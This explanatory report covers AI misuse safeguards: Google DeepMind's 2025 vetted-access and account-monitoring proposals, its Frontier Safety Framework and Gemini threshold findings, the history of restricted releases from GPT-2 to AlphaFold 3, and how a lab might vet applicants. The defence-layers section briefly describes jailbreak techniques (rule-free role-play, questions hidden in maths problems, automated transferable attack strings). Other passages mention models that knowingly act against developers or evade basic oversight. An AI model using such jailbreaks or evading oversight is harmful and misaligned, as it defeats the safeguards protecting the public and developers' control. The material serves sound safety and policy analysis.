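# Vetted access and account-level misuse detection in Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety

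## What did Google DeepMind propose in 2025?

In April 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence (AI) laboratory, proposed vetted access and account-level misuse detection as two ways for the developer of an AI system to keep people from doing serious harm with it. Under vetted access, the developer opens the system's most dangerous abilities only to users whose identity, trustworthiness and purpose it has checked. Under account-level detection, the developer uses the history and context of the whole account to judge whether someone is misusing the system, since a single message often looks innocent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) includes both proposals in its plan for how a developer might build very powerful AI without catastrophe.

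"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI systems by 2030, so they focus on measures that could be added quickly to current training methods, and they accept some imperfections in return. They consider only severe harm, "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", because harm on that scale is too serious to let happen before choosing defences. They call the approach exploratory and expect it to change.

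### Misuse and dangerous capabilities

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI largely by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against what its developer wanted. The paper does not cover honest mistakes by the system or harms that arise among many parties with no single one at fault. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters in practice because an identity check can stop a dishonest customer but would do little about a misaligned model.

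A dangerous capability is a model capability that would significantly increase a person's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has. Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they also serve legitimate work. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. If dangerous capabilities had no legitimate uses, there would be little reason to vet users, because the developer could withhold those capabilities from everyone without affecting legitimate work.

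### When the protections start

Monitoring can slow the system down, be expensive to run and flag harmless requests, and removing a capability from a model also takes it away from legitimate researchers. Shah and colleagues therefore propose that developers introduce the heavier protections only once tests show that the model has the capability to cause severe harm.

The procedure starts with threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might do severe harm with a model and how. From this they derive capability thresholds, the levels at which access to the model would significantly raise an actor's ability to cause that harm. Testers then measure how close the model is to each threshold, usually with indirect tests. For example, since it would be unethical to test whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a biological weapon, testers can check whether the chatbot helps someone pass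 a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Other tests give the model realistic tasks and software tools, or measure how much its help improves people's performance on a difficult task. Because developers cannot test continuously, they set an alert level below the threshold, by a margin measured in computing effort or months.

The results feed into a safety case, a term Shah and colleagues take from a British defence standard. The standard defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. While a model does badly on the tests, its developer can make an inability case, arguing that the model cannot cause the harm and so needs no special protections. Once the model does well, that argument fails, and the developer has to make what the paper calls a control safety case, showing that the protections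 keep the risk down.

Vetting and monitoring depend on tests of what a model can do, and Shah and colleagues list several reasons to worry about those tests. A threshold such as "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" is vague until someone decides which weapons count and how much help is too much. Testers can also underrate a model by failing to draw out its abilities. In one case the paper cites, researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times when they gave models software tools and let them reason step by step. The paper leaves open how much effort of this kind an evaluation needs. This matters because a developer who underrates a model will release it without the vetting and monitoring that its abilities call for.

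### The layers of defence

For a model past the threshold, Shah and colleagues combine seven kinds of measure, so that an attacker who gets through one meets another:

- Refusal training: developers train the model further, on examples of good behaviour, until it declines harmful requests.
- Capability suppression: developers try to make the model unable to do the dangerous thing at all, by filtering its training data or altering it afterwards.
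- Monitoring: the developer looks for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and intervenes before the user can do severe harm with them.
- Access restrictions: the developer opens dangerous capabilities only to vetted groups of users and approved uses.
- Weight security: the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief who had them could bypass most of the other layers.
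- Societal readiness: defenders use AI to harden society itself, for instance by patching flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.
- Red teaming: testers attack the system as a misuser would, with advantages such as full knowledge of the defences to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend.

Refusal training and capability suppression work inside the model, and Shah and colleagues gather discouraging evidence on both. Refusal training is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules, and others hide the harmful question inside a mathematics problem. Researchers have also automated the search for jailbreaks. One program found strings of text that worked on open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and the same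 strings then worked on closed commercial models. Part of the problem is that refusal training seems to mostly affect the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's answer. Making image-recognition systems robust to deliberately misleading pictures is a related problem, and it remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

Capability suppression is no more reliable. Researchers dispute whether any published method removes knowledge from a model, though the methods do make it harder to extract. Shah and colleagues conclude that a developer should not rely on the model alone. Developers also need monitoring and access restrictions to judge, from outside the model, who is asking and for what purpose.

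### How far the proposal goes

The paper covers monitoring in Section 5.4 and access restrictions in Section 5.5. Both sections describe what a developer can or could do, and Shah and colleagues call the measures "building blocks" for safety cases. Neither section commits Google DeepMind to a particular system.

Google DeepMind surveyed possible detectors for monitoring misuse, from small automatic classifiers to human reviewers, and the evidence a detector might use. That evidence can be a single request and the model's reply. It can also include the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the person, which lets the developer judge accounts instead of filtering messages. Google DeepMind noted that more extensive monitoring reduces privacy, adds friction for users, slows answers and costs more. It also noted that current research on combining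 detectors has not measured how much the combination helps.

When a detector finds misuse in a conversation, most of the responses Shah and colleagues discuss act on that conversation. The developer can block or rewrite the answer, end the conversation, prompt the model to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model. Action against the account gets much less attention. In their extended abstract, Shah and colleagues write that a developer could also restrict a user who often triggers the monitors. In Section 5.5, they note that some developers ban users who violate their usage policies, citing Anthropic. They do not propose how many flags should lead to a restriction, who should decide, or how a user might appeal.

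To restrict access to a capability, the developer needs a review process to decide which people and purposes qualify, and technical controls to give the capability only to those who pass. For the review process, the paper borrows from the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks make. After admitting a user, the developer keeps monitoring whether their requests match the declared purpose, and a user's record of past requests can count for or against admission.

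Shah and colleagues call misuse monitoring in AI "a nascent field" and access control "an emerging area" with many unexplored options. That caution is fair, since neither section includes estimates of how many people a laboratory could vet, what vetting would cost, how many legitimate users a detector would wrongly flag, or what share of misusers it would catch. A company would need to make these estimates itself to apply the proposal to a popular chatbot.

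### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind keeps its operating policy in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which Shah and colleagues describe as putting their misuse strategy into practice. Google DeepMind lists version 1.0 of the framework under May 2024, version 2.0 under February 2025 (two months before the paper), version 3.0 under September 2025 and version 3.1 under 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was very probably still in force in December 2026, because it was the newest version listed in late July and Google's October report on the Gemini 4 Argon model used a kind of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

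The core of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of critical capability levels, the points at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Three of them concern misuse:

| Critical capability level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats) | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
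| Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result |

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN threats, and another, "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model's ability to understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight. These additions soften the 2025 paper's all-or-nothing rule, as does Google's statement that, where appropriate, it applies protections before a model reaches a level.

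A model that reaches a misuse level goes through a fixed process before outside release. Staff assemble safeguards, test them by red teaming and other means, and write an assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case if the level is a critical one. An internal governance body then has to find that risk acceptable. The choice of safeguards is much less fixed. Google writes that they "may include" refusal training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws. Account moderation and user verification are the framework's names for account-level misuse detection and vetted access. Google's only guidance on carrying them out is a footnote citing Section 5 of the 2025 paper, which lists options.

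Two other parts of the process that matter for vetted access also depend on judgment. Google counts the scope of a release as part of its risk, so a small private release may need less protection than a public one. For release to a few trusted testers, it may skip the full capability assessment, provided the governance body judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Google also considers other companies' models. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk, so a competitor's weak safeguards can lower Google's own standard. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analyst frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

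### Which thresholds Gemini models have reached

Until 2026, work on protections for the critical level was mostly preparation. According to Google's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level.

Google's position changed in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. Google states in its safety report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for CBRN threats (for biological information) and the tracked level for stealth. This is weaker than a finding that Argon has reached any of these levels. But it undercuts the inability case for cyberattacks and biology, which depends on showing that the model lacks the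 capability. The argument for releasing Argon therefore has to rely on its protections.

Google says it added protections in response. According to thezvi, these include post-launch monitoring for intentional misuse, with several levels of classifiers and enforcement against accounts, though he finds the description vague. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes at most a page to post-launch monitoring and account enforcement and about two to trusted access, according to its contents list.

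Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives its scores on several security benchmarks, including 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, which Google ran without guardrails. The article reports no finding on the framework's thresholds. Google is releasing Carbon first to a subset of cyber defenders and then to more trusted partners through its Fairwind Program, and it plans to refine the safeguards before giving access to developers, businesses and consumers. In 2025, Shah and colleagues had suggested a form of staged deployment in which a developer releases a weaker version of a system first, learns from how people misuse it, and only then deploys a more capable one to a wider audience. Google also plans to use the early stage to gather feedback, but it is giving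 the first users the new model itself rather than a weaker version.

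## Where had restricted access to AI models been tried before?

AI companies had been restricting access to their models for six years before Google DeepMind published its proposal. OpenAI began in 2019 by publishing a small version of a model and holding back the larger ones.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

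Before releasing the full GPT-2 model to the public, OpenAI shared it with four research institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in it, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect its writing.

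Early results gave reason for caution. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but available detectors reached only the low to mid 90s. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI admitted was too low for the detector to be used alone. It released the full model anyway. Readers had rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further until it wrote propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but nobody had caught extremists doing this.

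By then the restriction was also becoming less effective. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI conceded in November that motivated people could build such models without its help. The delay allowed time for research, but it is impossible to tell whether it prevented any harm, since OpenAI had found no clear misuse of the model sizes it had already published.

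### GPT-3 and the review of applications

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on its own servers. From June 2020 it let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which allowed their software to send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and a company can change or withdraw access to an API if the model proves harmful, which it cannot do with a published model.

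Developers first had to apply to OpenAI's private beta, a trial open only to those it admitted. OpenAI then reviewed each admitted developer's product before it could launch. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the product was, who its users would be, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness counted heavily because a product that writes anything on request is easier to abuse than one with a narrow task. OpenAI preferred products that kept a person in the loop, limited the length of texts or stayed on a fixed topic. It also cut off customers whose products harassed or deceived people.

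OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021, crediting progress with its safeguards, but kept reviewing products before launch (OpenAI, 2021). It dropped that review in March 2023, a change it described in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* as "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". According to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*, the company added that it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of products. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, said that a major aim was to become "super friendly to developers".

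A high approval rate could mean that the review deterred bad applicants, or equally that reviewers could not recognise them from a product description. OpenAI's experience after launch suggests that reviewers would at least have struggled to know what to look for. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be common. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of generated texts to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study found that the limit had little effect on violations. Reviewing intended uses works only as well as the company can predict abuse, while monitoring lets it correct its predictions.

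OpenAI also became more permissive about commercial uses. In 2021 its guidance steered outside developers away from open-ended chatbots, but by 2023 it was selling them the model behind ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot, and naming Snapchat's chatbot among the first products to use it. Access to the image generator DALL·E 2 widened faster. OpenAI admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022, and by September, when it ended the waiting list, the product had more than 1.5 million users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

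### Structured access as a theory

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, developed the GPT-3 arrangement into a general theory. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which lets people use the system safely without handing it over to them.

Shevlane thinks the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the procedures around it. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, it can leave medical text out of the training data, or it can vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Use controls alone are not enough, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it until the built-in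 restrictions disappear, or pass it to people the developer never vetted.

Shevlane argues against publishing weights on the grounds that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Through an interface, a developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information private. A developer that can only choose which information to publish has no good option, he argues, because users end up with either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

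By this reasoning, GPT-2 was not a case of structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at every task, harmful or not, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. Shevlane discusses ways to protect a model on a user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, but he calls this "an uphill struggle". A developer that runs the model itself can require users to log in, monitor what they do, change the rules and ban people who break them. Both of Google DeepMind's measures depend on this arrangement because they require user accounts to vet and monitor.

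### The scale of release options

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) placed these choices on a six-level scale. She worked at Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, and had earlier been first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or see results that the developer selects | DeepMind's Gopher |
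| Gradual or staged | Use or download more over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's website or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software, sometimes adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect everything, including the training data | BLOOM |

Each step towards openness makes outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works best where the developer runs the model, because people who have downloaded a model can send the files to anyone without the developer seeing. Even with hosted models, users can share passwords or screens. Staged release also fails if the weights leak early. Stability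 AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Solaiman also tracked the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Large companies became more closed after GPT-2. Google and DeepMind, then separate parts of Alphabet, developed fully closed systems most often, while OpenAI most often chose the middle of the scale. For Google, vetted access was therefore partly a way to open models that it might earlier have kept to itself.

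### Access for an approved purpose

Microsoft tied access to a declared purpose more strictly than OpenAI had. When it put Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a particular person's voice, on general sale, it required customers to apply for access, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access*. In June 2022 it extended this policy, called Limited Access, to face recognition, and gave existing customers a year to win approval or lose the service. The restriction covers features that identify a person or check whether two pictures show the same person. Microsoft left face detection, which only finds faces in a picture, open to everyone.

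A customer chooses a purpose from Microsoft's list when registering and may use the service only for that purpose. In 2025, Microsoft's published rules also limited access to customers who worked directly with one of its account teams, and the company was not taking requests to become such a customer. It rejected applications from personal email addresses and usually answered within five to ten business days. Customers who wanted changes to the content filters or abuse monitoring on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft also sells, had to register too. For synthetic voices, Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms require the customer to guarantee that the person whose voice it copies has given explicit written permission.

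Since June 2020, Microsoft has refused to let police departments in the United States use its face recognition for any purpose. It has promised to keep the ban until the country has strong regulation grounded in human rights. This is the only restriction described here whose end depends on a change in the law rather than on the company's judgment of its own product.

The Microsoft rules have mostly held. In June 2026 Microsoft still restricted its face service to customers and partners who work with its account teams, and banned police use in the United States. In May, SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that custom voices and custom avatars (synthetic video presenters) still needed Microsoft's review, which typically took one to two weeks. The rules may be loosening, however. In June Microsoft (2026) began to let customers create avatars from photographs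 themselves, which it had previously limited to a small number of partners, though it is unclear whether customers must still register first.

Google DeepMind had already restricted access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It first offered the model only through a website with a limited range of predictions. On 11 November 2024 it published the code and began to give out the weights on request. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the weights are available for non-commercial use to universities, non-profit and research institutes, and educational, journalistic and government bodies.

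Applicants for the *AlphaFold 3* weights fill in an online form. Under the 2026 terms, Google approves requests at its "sole discretion", promises an answer in two to three business days and forbids anyone to use weights obtained from another source. The instructions universities give their staff suggest that Google checks applications lightly. Boston University tells researchers to give the university's web address and state whether they will share the weights with colleagues. They receive a download link by email within a few hours to a few days. The University of Hong Kong tells each user to request a personal copy, as the terms require.

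On Solaiman's scale this is gated downloading, the form of gating she considers unreliable. Shevlane's objection also applies, because Google cannot take back a file or see what its holder does with it. The personal-copy rule gives Google a legal claim against someone who shares the weights but does not prevent sharing. But AlphaFold 3 may not have needed stronger controls. According to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*, Google DeepMind justified the earlier website-only stage as a way to support research while protecting its commercial interests. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold commercially, and a rule against commercial use helps protect those interests even if a few copies leak.

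### Who gets to decide

Critics object that closed access leaves too much power with a few companies. Solaiman writes that companies rich in data and computing power already shape how AI develops, and that deciding who may use a model adds to their influence. These companies are mostly in Western countries, but their models affect people everywhere. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot study it in depth, and the people most harmed by AI rarely work at the companies that make it.

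GPT-3's release supports part of this complaint. Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic access programme in September 2020, but OpenAI started with what it called a very limited number of researchers and gave priority to projects on fairness and representation. In the same month, it licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Researchers who do get access also have reason to be cautious, because a company could withdraw it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, partly to remove that fear.

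Shevlane answers that structured access does not have to leave the decision to companies. Governments could set rules on who may have which capabilities, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to minors, and could require developers to let outside researchers examine their models. An independent body could host many developers' models and apply common standards. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. Anyone who downloads it can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it, and he thinks a shared say is closer to what democracy means. The weak would not necessarily benefit most, either. Handcuffs are useful mainly to police officers, who have the legal right to arrest people, and an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss.

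The second half of Shevlane's reply is stronger than the first, because free access to a model does not give users a say in its rules, and critics who want accountability need another way to get it. But Shevlane's remedies depend on outside bodies, and in all of these cases the company itself decided whom to admit. Microsoft, like Google, decides at its "sole discretion" who may use its face service. Shevlane also offers researchers only the possibility of deeper access through the interface, for instance by sending the developer a tool to run on the model and getting the results back.

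### Evidence, checks and commercial pressure

Google DeepMind's 2025 proposal would restrict access to a model when tests show that it has crossed a defined threshold of danger. None of these companies restricted a model for that reason. OpenAI acted on forecasts about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Speech Technology's *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities* reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, defended the voice rules by writing that it was "easy to imagine" people using the technology to impersonate others. It was reasonable to fear impersonation and to act before anyone was harmed, but a restriction based on a forecast is hard to defend later because the company has no measurement to show that the danger remains.

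The checks relied largely on what applicants wrote about themselves and on evidence that they belonged to an organisation, such as a work email address or an existing sales relationship. The published conditions do not mention know-your-customer checks. These methods might keep out a casual misuser, but someone with a university post and a plausible project would pass them easily, and a competent researcher without an institution might fail.

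The restrictions also differed greatly in how long they lasted:

| Restriction | Began | Status | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | February 2019 | Ended November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-3 waiting list | June 2020 | Ended November 2021 | 17 months |
| GPT-3 product review | By September 2020 | Ended March 2023 | About 2.5 years |
| DALL·E 2 waiting list | March 2022 | Ended September 2022 | 6 months |
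| Microsoft face recognition | June 2022 | In force June 2026 | At least 4 years |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | November 2024 | In force August 2026 | At least 21 months |

Commercial pressure explains much of the difference. OpenAI needed to sell GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 widely, and it lost customers by keeping applicants waiting. Face recognition was a small part of Microsoft's cloud business, and its rules favour customers who already deal with its sales staff. Google's limit on AlphaFold 3 protects a sister company's market. OpenAI's monitoring also improved over the same years, so pressure to sell was probably not the only cause. Gemini is closer to GPT-3 than to AlphaFold 3 in this respect, since Google earns more when more people use it.

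## How would a laboratory decide who gets access, and for what?

Shah and colleagues propose one policy on purposes and another on people, and an applicant has to satisfy both. The laboratory needs the two policies because a respected scientist may want the model for work that it should not support, and a useful proposal may come from a stranger. OpenAI and Microsoft had already asked about purposes when they reviewed applications. The 2025 proposal adds checks on people, modelled on those used by banks and DNA synthesis companies. Both industries have tried for years to keep out dangerous customers, so their results give some idea of what a laboratory could expect.

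### Writing the use-case policy

The laboratory starts with a use-case policy that sets out which purposes qualify for access to a dual-use capability. Shah and colleagues suggest basing it on threat modelling and a cost-benefit analysis. The laboratory can reuse the threat models behind its capability thresholds, but analysts would also need to work out which of the model's abilities help at each step of an attack. They would then ask who else needs those abilities and what those people would lose if refused access. Shah and colleagues give no example of a finished policy.

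A more concrete design comes from Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. He starts with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs the answer, but so might someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous, and the wording does not show which of them is asking. Wybitul would have experts divide a sensitive subject into small pieces of knowledge, judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends, and attach a level of verification to it. His illustration for the biology of pathogens has three levels:

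| Risk | Example | What the user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

The system would refuse riskier requests by default and tell the user which verification they would need to get access. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for separating riskier material from the rest, because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may not be so easy to separate, since every piece of it may also be essential for harmless work.

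He also estimates that if a laboratory demanded verification for every question about pathogens, however innocent, it would inconvenience users on about 0.85% of queries. That is not far above the 0.5% or so that one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refuses. The average is a little misleading, though, because nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on biologists and medical researchers, the legitimate users the policy is meant to serve.

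In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five finer categories, or tiers, for a related problem, the data that developers use to train biological models. The lowest tier covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The second covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The third covers data on how viruses spread among animals and cross between species, and the fourth covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity. The top tier covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since researchers then need to share data quickly. A use-case policy could adopt the same exception.

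Bloomfield and colleagues present the tiers as hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs data on what a virus does to predict what it will do. But several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and if this holds generally, Bloomfield and colleagues would have to redraw the tiers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), AI companies and governments have not set clear and consistent boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest biological risks. Two careful laboratories could therefore write different policies, and one might accept an applicant whom the other refused.

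### The statement of intended use

The applicant then explains what they want the capability for. Shah and colleagues compare this explanation to the protocols that biologists submit to Institutional Review Entities, the committees at many universities that approve dual-use research.

An AI company would know much less about a proposed use than a university committee knows about an experiment. The committee judges one experiment, with a named organism, a set method and a known room, and its members work at the same institution as the researcher and can inspect the work in person. An AI company would receive a few paragraphs from a stranger about a general-purpose tool, and the stranger may not know in advance what they will ask it. The American rules behind the committees are also unsettled. In May 2025 a presidential order required the White House science office to revise the 2024 policy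 on dual-use research within 120 days. Legis1 (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still could not determine whether the office had done so.

The laboratory can at least check whether the statement is plausible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how sellers of advanced computing could do this. The customer declares its line of business, the work it plans to run and where it will run it, and acknowledges a list of prohibited uses. A reviewer, who may be an accredited auditor, then compares the declaration with official records. If a company registered as a furniture importer asked for help with virology, it would need to explain why. The check catches careless lies, but a liar can set up a shell company with records that match the story. The paper describes the method as one layer of enforcement that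 will not stop the most determined adversaries.

A statement is more useful if it still binds the user after approval. Shah and colleagues suggest monitoring later requests and penalising users who let unauthorised people into the account. They also suggest restricting fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data, because customers could add dangerous abilities that the review never considered. The laboratory might require customers to submit their data so that its staff can do the training and test the result.

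### Checking the applicant

The checks on people come mainly from banking. Under American law, chiefly the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. It collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verifies them, usually against a government document. It also checks whether the customer is on lists of known or suspected terrorists.

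Banks apply enhanced due diligence to riskier customers, such as those with ties to countries where financial crime is common. A bank may ask an organisation to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It may also search the news for reports linking the customer to crime (an adverse media search), and its staff may review past transactions by hand. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers ask for government identification, search terrorist lists and the media, and read the applicant's past queries, much as a bank reviews past transactions. They mention sanctions only in connection with internet addresses in sanctioned countries, but a company that checks names against terrorist lists could easily add sanctions lists.

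| Check | What the reviewer learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | The applicant is a real, named person | What the person intends |
| Terrorist and sanctions lists | Whether a government has already named the applicant | Anything about people whom no government has noticed |
| Beneficial owners | Who stands behind a company | Which employees will use the model, and how |
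| Adverse media | Earlier reports of crime | Whether a report is accurate or concerns someone else of the same name |
| Past queries | How the applicant has used the model so far | What they have done elsewhere, or would do with a more capable model |

Most of these checks screen for people who already have a bad record. Someone planning a first attack, with a valid passport and no convictions, would pass nearly all of them. Wybitul expects simple identity checks, which he estimates cost under $2 per person, to deter some people and to leave a trail for investigators after an incident. For the riskiest knowledge, he would rely on existing professional certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens, which give some evidence of a person's training and conduct. He also warns that tying real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

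### Three applicants

Suppose a laboratory has a model that could significantly help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its use-case policy allows people to use the cyber capability to test systems they own or have permission to test, and the biology capability for research that an institution's review committee has approved. The laboratory receives three applications.

A hospital's security team wants to use the model to find flaws in the hospital's computers before criminals do. Official records confirm that the hospital exists, and the head of the team has a passport and a hospital email address. A private company owns the hospital, so the reviewer checks the beneficial owners and finds nothing troubling. The decision then depends on the use-case policy, which was written for requests like this one, to defend one's own network. But the team also wants to test its infusion pumps,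 which deliver drugs to patients, and that request is harder to judge. The hospital owns the pumps, but another company wrote their software, and a flaw in it would affect every hospital with the same pumps.

No document settles whether such a pump counts as a system the hospital owns. The reviewer could insist on the manufacturer's permission, which might take months, or allow the tests and trust the team to report its findings only to the manufacturer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes ways to give defenders better access to AI than attackers get, which suggests the reviewer should lean towards approval. The proposal still depends on controlling who can use which capabilities, and under what conditions, so a reviewer who approves the tests would want to limit the approval to named team members and devices.

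The second applicant is a professor of virology who wants help predicting which changes to a virus would let it escape existing vaccines, so that her group can design a better one. She passes every identity and reputation check in minutes, since she has a university post, a long list of publications and a biosafety certificate. Her university's committee has approved the project. Her request is harder to judge under the use-case policy, because the predictions would also interest someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. Data of this kind fall into the top two tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

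The committee's approval shows only that the university accepts the risk of the professor's experiments, in her building, with her staff. The laboratory has to decide whether it accepts the risk of the model's answers, which she can copy and her students may read. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct danger because they can bypass verification and monitoring. The reviewer must weigh the value of a vaccine against a small chance that somebody in the group will misuse the model, and cannot quantify either. One compromise is the trusted research environment that Bloomfield and colleagues describe for sensitive data. Approved researchers bring their programs to a secure computer system, and only results that pass a check can leave it. The professor could work with the model there, though less conveniently.

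The third applicant works alone and has no employer, company or certificate. He looks for flaws in free software that thousands of companies use and reports them to the volunteers who maintain it, which is at least as useful as the hospital's purpose. His passport is genuine and his name appears on no list, but he has no company whose beneficial owners could be checked, and the reviewer has no institution's records to compare with his statement. Under the rule Microsoft set for its face recognition service, which rejected personal email addresses, he would have failed before anyone read his application.

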